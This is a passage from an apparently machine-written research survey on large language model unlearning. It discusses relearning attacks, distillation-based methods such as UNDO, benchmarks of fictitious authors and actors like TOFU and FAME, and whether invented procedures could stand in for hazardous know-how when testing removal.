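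A later retest of JensUn limits this result but doesn't overturn it. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that some knowledge came back after relearning, and that less came back with a revised version called JensUn++. Other promising methods were also only partly durable. LOCUS lost most of its effect under further training, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that some recovery was still possible with CIR.

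The ranking of unlearning methods can also change from one test to another. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found gradient difference and NPO generally more resistant than RMU to relearning on the same subject, but in Singh and colleagues' tests, RMU was far more resistant than gradient difference. A method's durability on one set of facts is therefore a poor guide to its durability on another set, and probably a worse guide to its durability on procedures.

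### Copying behaviour into new weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that training a model to match a reference model's answers, the goal of many unlearning methods, can suppress a skill without removing it. They trained one small model on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and a reference model without multiplication or division. They then trained the first model to imitate the reference model's output probabilities until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on multiplication and division, the imitator learned them much faster than the reference model. It had kept much of what it needed to multiply, even though it had behaved like a model that couldn't.

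Distillation trains a new model, called the student, to imitate another model's outputs. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same reference model relearned about as slowly as the reference model itself. The student learns only what those outputs convey, and it has no old weights in which a hidden ability could survive.

In practice there is no reference model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. Students trained this way relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The students' resistance to relearning depended on the quality of the teacher. RMU produced a teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, while a method that pushes the model towards uniform guesses produced a teacher with 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's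 student was less resistant to relearning.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. It starts from the weights

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to replace. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = 1$ only noise remains. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. It also made unlearning more durable on WMDP. For a leading commercial model, even 60% of the cost of retraining would be an enormous sum.

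The arithmetic experiment is closer to removing a procedure than most work on relearning, because multiplication builds on addition, which the student was supposed to keep. It also avoids the problem of leakage between questions by comparing each model with a reference model that received the same further training. Speed of relearning is still an imperfect measure, as Rosati and colleagues showed with a filtered model. And if unlearning the recipe has also damaged the teacher's knowledge of yeast, distillation will pass that damage on to the student.

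## Fictitious procedures as ground truth

Lee and colleagues could tell how much multiplication had survived in their small models because they had also trained a reference model that never learned to multiply. Nobody has a reference model that never learned to bake bread, but training one for invented knowledge takes little compute. Researchers make up facts and fine-tune a finished model on them, which means training it further on a small dataset. Because no earlier training text contained those facts, a second copy that learns everything except the forget set can serve as the reference model, as in DUSK. Kale and Harris trained a similar retain-only reference for ConceptGuard.

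A reference model also gives relearning tests a proper control. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training an unlearned model on harmless data tended to bring back forgotten material. Ideally, the same training would not produce that material in a model retrained without the forget set.

### Two hundred invented authors

For TOFU, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. When they let GPT-4 choose the details in a trial run with 50 authors, most were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often contained words such as "tides" and "shadows". For the final version, the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and other attributes in advance. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

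After unlearning, a model should know no more about the forgotten authors than the reference model does. TOFU tests this by comparing how probable a model finds right and wrong answers. Each question $q$ has a reworded right answer $\tilde a$ and five wrong answers $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_5$ in the same form. For instance, the right answer might give an author's genre as historical fiction and a wrong one as romance. The truth ratio is

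$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents keep long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. If a model gives the right answer an adjusted probability of 0.8 and the wrong ones an average of 0.2, the ratio is 0.25. A model that has never met the author has little reason to prefer any of the answers, so its ratio is closer to 1.

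Forget quality compares these ratios over the whole forget set. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the reference model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two,

$$D = \max_x \big|F_U(x) - F_R(x)\big|,$$

and converts it into a p-value. A high p-value means that the test can't tell the models apart, which counts as good forgetting. For the 20-author forget set, a model that had learned every author and unlearned none scored about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. Reference models trained on different shares of the data scored between 0.77 and 0.99 against one another.

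None of the four methods in the original paper reached a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold, when forgetting two authors. On the larger forget sets, models that scored well had become unusable. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) later reported a p-value of 0.99 for two authors, but that is weaker evidence than it looks. Two authors provide only 40 questions, so the test detects a difference only if $D$ exceeds about 0.30. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a $D$ of about 0.10 is enough. A test of one procedure would probably have few questions too, so a high p-value would be weak evidence that the model had forgotten it.

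A model that produces gibberish can also earn a good score, because it may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, which gives a ratio near 1, much like the reference model's. Maini and colleagues therefore report forget quality alongside a separate score for usefulness. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways TOFU's measures can mislead. After gradient ascent, a small Llama model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always", and its scores on the forgotten answer fell to zero. After NPO, the model answered a question about which language another author writes in with "She mainly writes in English." This answer was correct, but the probability of the original wording had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06.

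*K-Bench* (2026) also objects that a model can get a high forget-quality score by refusing to answer. Refusal alone doesn't guarantee a high score, because the truth ratio is calculated from the probabilities of fixed answers, not from the model's replies. One of the four original methods trained the model to say it didn't know, and its score also stayed below 0.05 with two authors.

### Whole people and single facts

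In TOFU, the model has to forget everything about a person at once. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) also tests the removal of single facts. Its dataset describes 1,000 invented film actors and directors, 200 in each of five languages, each with 20 facts such as a birthplace, an award or a phone number. The model has to forget certain people altogether in one version of the task, and only some facts about a person in the other. For each version, the researchers trained a "Gold" model on the retain set alone.

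The table shows how closely a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's answers matched the correct wording, on a scale up to 100. KL minimisation is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set.

| Model | Whole people: forget | Whole people: keep | Single facts: forget | Single facts: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.5 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Gold | 29.2 | 86.3 | 31.3 | 83.6 |
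| Gradient ascent | 34.7 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Gradient difference | 63.8 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 75.3 |
| KL minimisation | 38.1 | 75.2 | 64.6 | 63.8 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.1 | 92.3 | 65.4 | 89.8 |

The Gold model scored 29.2 on people who weren't in its training data, largely because a correct answer repeats words from the question. The right target for forgetting is therefore about 29, and a score of 0.1 is far too low. Savelli and colleagues point out that if a model answers "I don't know" only about certain people, this reveals that it was once trained on them. The Gold model makes up an answer instead. It gave one actor's date of birth as 26 July 1984; the correct date was 21 March 1987. After KL minimisation, the model answered 18 January 1987, which is wrong but has the right year. One example can't show whether the matching year is a coincidence or a trace of the original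 fact.

Single facts were much harder to remove selectively than whole people. On whole people, KL minimisation closed 82% of the gap to the Gold model and lost about 5 points on the people to keep. On single facts, it wasn't selective, losing about 15 points on both the facts to remove and the facts to keep. Training the model to say it didn't know was more selective but closed only 29% of the gap. On a model with 3 billion weights, no method removed single facts noticeably better than plain further training on the facts to keep. Removing someone's address while keeping their films is a little like removing a procedure while keeping its component facts, except that none of the 20 facts depends on the others.

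### The argument for inventing procedures

Researchers could extend this approach to procedures by inventing one that no model has been trained on and teaching it to one copy of a model, along with the facts it relies on. They would teach a second copy only the facts. If they can score the facts and the procedure separately, the second copy shows what the first should be like after ideal unlearning. No one would have to write or publish anything dangerous to run this test. Its results would show how well an unlearning method works on real hazards if the model also stores and loses the invented procedure much as it would one from pretraining, and if real hazardous procedures behave in the same way.

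No published benchmark appears to teach invented multi-step procedures and score their component facts separately. Qiu and colleagues list several benchmarks with fictitious content, including TOFU, all of which test models with short questions or text to complete. In a September 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues classify benchmarks by target, such as facts about a person, copyrighted text or hazardous knowledge, and none of the targets they list is an invented procedure.

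The nearest existing work uses real procedures. Zhao and colleagues made models forget algorithms and tried to get them to rebuild each one. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a similar test with a text-search algorithm. Because that test is meant to show whether a model can make a discovery unaided, the model would also have to forget the prerequisite explanations, which a safety developer would want to keep.

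### An invented procedure may be guessable

Morvel is an invented bread made from ordinary flour, water, salt and yeast. A model with no training data about morvel would still suggest mixing the dough, letting it rise, shaping it and baking it, because most of the procedure is the same as for real bread.

The reference model at least makes the problem visible. If $s_o$, $s_u$ and $s_r$ are the scores of the original, unlearned and reference models, the share of the taught knowledge that unlearning removed is

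$$\frac{s_o - s_u}{s_o - s_r}.$$

If the taught model writes a working morvel recipe 90% of the time and the reference model does so 60% of the time, perfect unlearning would lower the success rate by only 30 points. Even TOFU has some of this problem. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B scored 0.364 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, on questions about fictitious authors. Much of that score probably comes from repeating the question, but an invented procedure gives a model more clues to guess from than an invented birthday does. If a language model writes the procedure, as GPT-4 wrote the biographies, the steps may also be the ones that other language models are most likely to generate.

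Researchers can instead invent an arbitrary procedure. Morvel dough might need eleven folds and a rest of exactly 43 minutes. No model would guess those figures, so forgetting is easy to measure. But the procedure is then close to a list of unrelated details, like random birthdays, and its steps no longer follow from the component facts. The experiment would therefore not test the main objection to removing procedures, that a model can work them out again.

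The facts could be invented too, for example by describing a yeast that works faster in the cold. General knowledge would then be little help in guessing the steps. However, the model would have learned these facts in the same short round of fine-tuning as the procedure, and none of its other knowledge would depend on them. Whether they survived the procedure's removal would therefore be weak evidence about facts on real yeast, which the model learned from thousands of texts. To be informative, an invented procedure would have to follow partly from its facts without being obvious, and nobody has established how to write one while models keep getting better at reasoning.

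### Knowing the text or knowing the procedure

A model must acquire procedural know-how before anyone can measure its loss. Fine-tuning may teach a model to recite a procedure without teaching it to adapt or correct one. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) calls it an open question whether models can acquire procedural knowledge from descriptions in their training data. The fine-tuning experiments of Chang and colleagues are discouraging because the models nearly memorised how-to documents, yet the steps they wrote hardly improved.

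Models can recall even single facts less reliably when the wording differs from the training text. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, studied how models learn and lose facts about invented people. In the paper's 2025 preprint, Llama 2 7B gave the facts an average probability of 0.95 in the sentences used for fine-tuning, but only 0.47 in sentences worded differently. Fine-tuning on three wordings of each fact raised the average for differently worded sentences to 0.68.

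A tester therefore has to check what the model learned before measuring how much of it was removed. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) recommends this check for models that process both images and text, after finding that one published benchmark failed it. Reordering the answer options cut the gap between the trained model and its reference from 0.18–0.21 to 0.05–0.11, which means that much of the apparent knowledge was about the position of the correct answer.

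Researchers can score the parts of a task and the whole separately, and the two scores can move in different directions. In *From Execution to Capability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to scientific problems, which a stronger model had produced using written procedures. On problems held back from training, accuracy on individual sub-steps fell from 29.3% to 27.9%, while the share of whole problems solved rose from 3.3% to 10.0%. Those percentages would be consistent with a set of 30 problems, which would mean the number solved rose from one to three. The sub-steps were parts of the solution, so scoring well on them isn't the same as knowing the component facts.

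Scoring a whole procedure is less reliable than scoring its component facts. *StepBench* (2026), which draws 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow, uses a language model to link each critical failure to the steps involved. These links would help locate what a model had lost, but Chang and colleagues found that people agreed poorly on where the first critical failure occurs.

Answers about an invented procedure are harder to score because nobody can carry out the procedure to test them. A judge can accept an unfamiliar method for baking real bread if it would produce a loaf, but can check a method for baking morvel, an invented bread, only against the inventor's text. A question about rescuing a failed batch of morvel has a right answer only if the inventor has also decided how the dough behaves. Adaptation and correction, the parts of know-how furthest from recitation, are therefore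 the hardest to score.

### The effect of how the text is written

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri's main experiments show that the result of unlearning depends on the text that taught the knowledge. They used the invented family from Wu and Yadav's study of deep unlearning and the authors from TOFU. The facts stayed the same, and only the wording and arrangement of the training text changed. They then removed some of the facts in two ways. One was gradient ascent. The other, called a task vector, trains a copy of the model intensively on the facts to forget and moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

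$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta_{\text{original}}).$$

A larger $\alpha$ removes more. Varying the strength of each method showed how much of the knowledge it was meant to keep the model lost for each amount of forgetting.

Facts were harder to remove if the model had learned them in three wordings instead of one. Removal became easier when only the facts to keep had three wordings. Using three wordings for all the facts gave a better trade-off between removing some and keeping the rest than using one. The researchers had suspected that varied wording might help a model organise its knowledge, which would make individual facts easier to target.

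The arrangement of the text also affected how easily facts could be removed. When a model was trained on paragraphs that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, removing one kind without the other was very difficult. Removal was easier when the forget set consisted of whole paragraphs, or when the facts shared a paragraph but each had its own sentence.

Real recipes mostly resemble the difficult case, where the text mixes facts and steps. A baking book may explain in one sentence that dough needs longer in the cold because yeast slows down, and thousands of other books give the same advice in different words. The facts about yeast also appear in many wordings elsewhere, which should help to protect them. An experimenter who invents a procedure decides whether facts and steps share sentences and how many wordings each gets. A method may look selective when each fact and step has its own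 sentence, but much worse when the text combines them. Either result would partly reflect how the experimenter wrote the text, and might not hold for procedures in general.

### Taught late or learned early

Knowledge added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, as Deeb and Roger suspected after their test with random birthdays. Other direct comparisons mostly agree. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) taught Llama 2 7B about invented people and compared them with celebrities it already knew, using the same number of questions for each. The model's knowledge of the invented people was more vulnerable to unlearning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found the same in a model that processes images, where knowledge of invented faces and landmarks, added by fine-tuning, collapsed much faster than knowledge of real ones.

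In a more complicated comparison, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, selected real facts, most of which Llama 3.1 8B already knew, and fine-tuned one copy of the model on them. They then tried to remove rare or popular facts about cities from both copies. The table gives ROUGE scores before and after unlearning.

| Facts and method | Model | Facts to forget | Facts to keep |
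|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, gradient ascent | Pretrained only | 0.69 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.72 |
| Rare, gradient ascent | Fine-tuned | 0.99 → 0.35 | 0.99 → 0.93 |
| Rare, NPO | Pretrained only | 0.69 → 0.45 | 0.87 → 0.79 |
| Rare, NPO | Fine-tuned | 0.99 → 0.43 | 0.99 → 0.94 |
| Popular, gradient ascent | Pretrained only | 0.77 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.86 |
| Popular, gradient ascent | Fine-tuned | 0.94 → 0.21 | 0.99 → 0.73 |
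| Popular, NPO | Pretrained only | 0.77 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.89 |
| Popular, NPO | Fine-tuned | 0.94 → 0.36 | 0.99 → 0.85 |

On rare facts, the fine-tuned model forgot more of the targeted facts and kept more of the others. Gradient difference was an exception, lowering both models' scores on rare facts by about 0.23. On popular facts, the pretrained model's score rose after unlearning. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that unlearning acted as extra training on familiar material. But a method designed to make an answer less likely shouldn't teach it, and ROUGE counts matching words, so the rise could also reflect a change in how the model phrases its answers.

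This experiment shows that fine-tuning a model on the target before unlearning can change the outcome of unlearning, even when the facts are the same. Any experiment that teaches a procedure and then removes it includes this kind of fine-tuning. However, this experiment doesn't compare old knowledge with new, because every fact was already in the model's pretraining data and fine-tuning repeated it, whereas a model would learn an invented procedure from fine-tuning alone.

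How often a fact appears in the training data also matters. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), unlearning seemed to remove frequent and infrequent facts equally well from a very small model when researchers tested it with questions. When the model completed biographies instead, it still reproduced a larger share of the frequent facts, by about 20 percentage points.

*The Silence of the Facts* (2026), from the group behind *Anatomy of Unlearning*, reports a related effect. After gradient ascent on popular facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41% on the facts it was supposed to keep, compared with 87% after gradient ascent on rare ones. All the models had first been fine-tuned on the whole dataset. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model had scored 0.05 on the rare facts and 0.54 on the popular ones. The rare facts were almost as new to the model as invented ones, so the contrast is partly between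 knowledge from fine-tuning and knowledge from pretraining.

Model size had a larger harmful effect on popular facts, which were harder to remove from bigger models. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) reports a more favourable trend with TOFU's invented authors. Larger Qwen2.5 models memorised more of the biographies, but after unlearning they had forgotten roughly as much as the smaller ones and kept more of their usefulness. The two studies used different models and methods, so size may not be the whole explanation. If it is, a trend measured on invented facts runs opposite to the trend for well-known real ones.

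Training a model from scratch with fictitious text in its pretraining data would separate the effect of the text being fictitious from the effect of teaching it after pretraining. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri left this for future work because of the cost.

### From invented procedures to real hazards

Invented knowledge may resemble knowledge of hazardous procedures fairly well in some respects. A specialised procedure, like a rare fact, probably appears in few training documents. Its component facts, however, may be very common. In an experiment that teaches both together, the model sees the facts only as briefly as the procedure, whereas a real model would have seen them far more often. That could make the facts easier to preserve than the experiment suggests, or give the model more ways to rebuild the procedure.

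The forget set is a bigger difference. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that TOFU supplies exact lists of what to forget and keep, and that finding such lists is a major challenge in practice. The inventor of a procedure knows every sentence that taught it, while a developer facing a real hazard has only samples of the relevant text. An invented procedure also has only the routes its inventor wrote, but a model may have learned other routes to a real hazard from texts that nobody thought to include.

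Most of these differences make the invented case easier, so failure there is more informative than success. If a method can't remove a newly taught procedure without losing the facts taught beside it, even with a complete forget set, it is unlikely to do better on a real procedure. FAME's results on single facts are already a modest negative result of this kind. The inference from invented to real procedures is weaker if the experimenter has linked facts and steps unusually closely, or if the real facts have much more support elsewhere in the training data. Success is a useful preliminary result, but the method would still need testing on procedures that models learned in pretraining.
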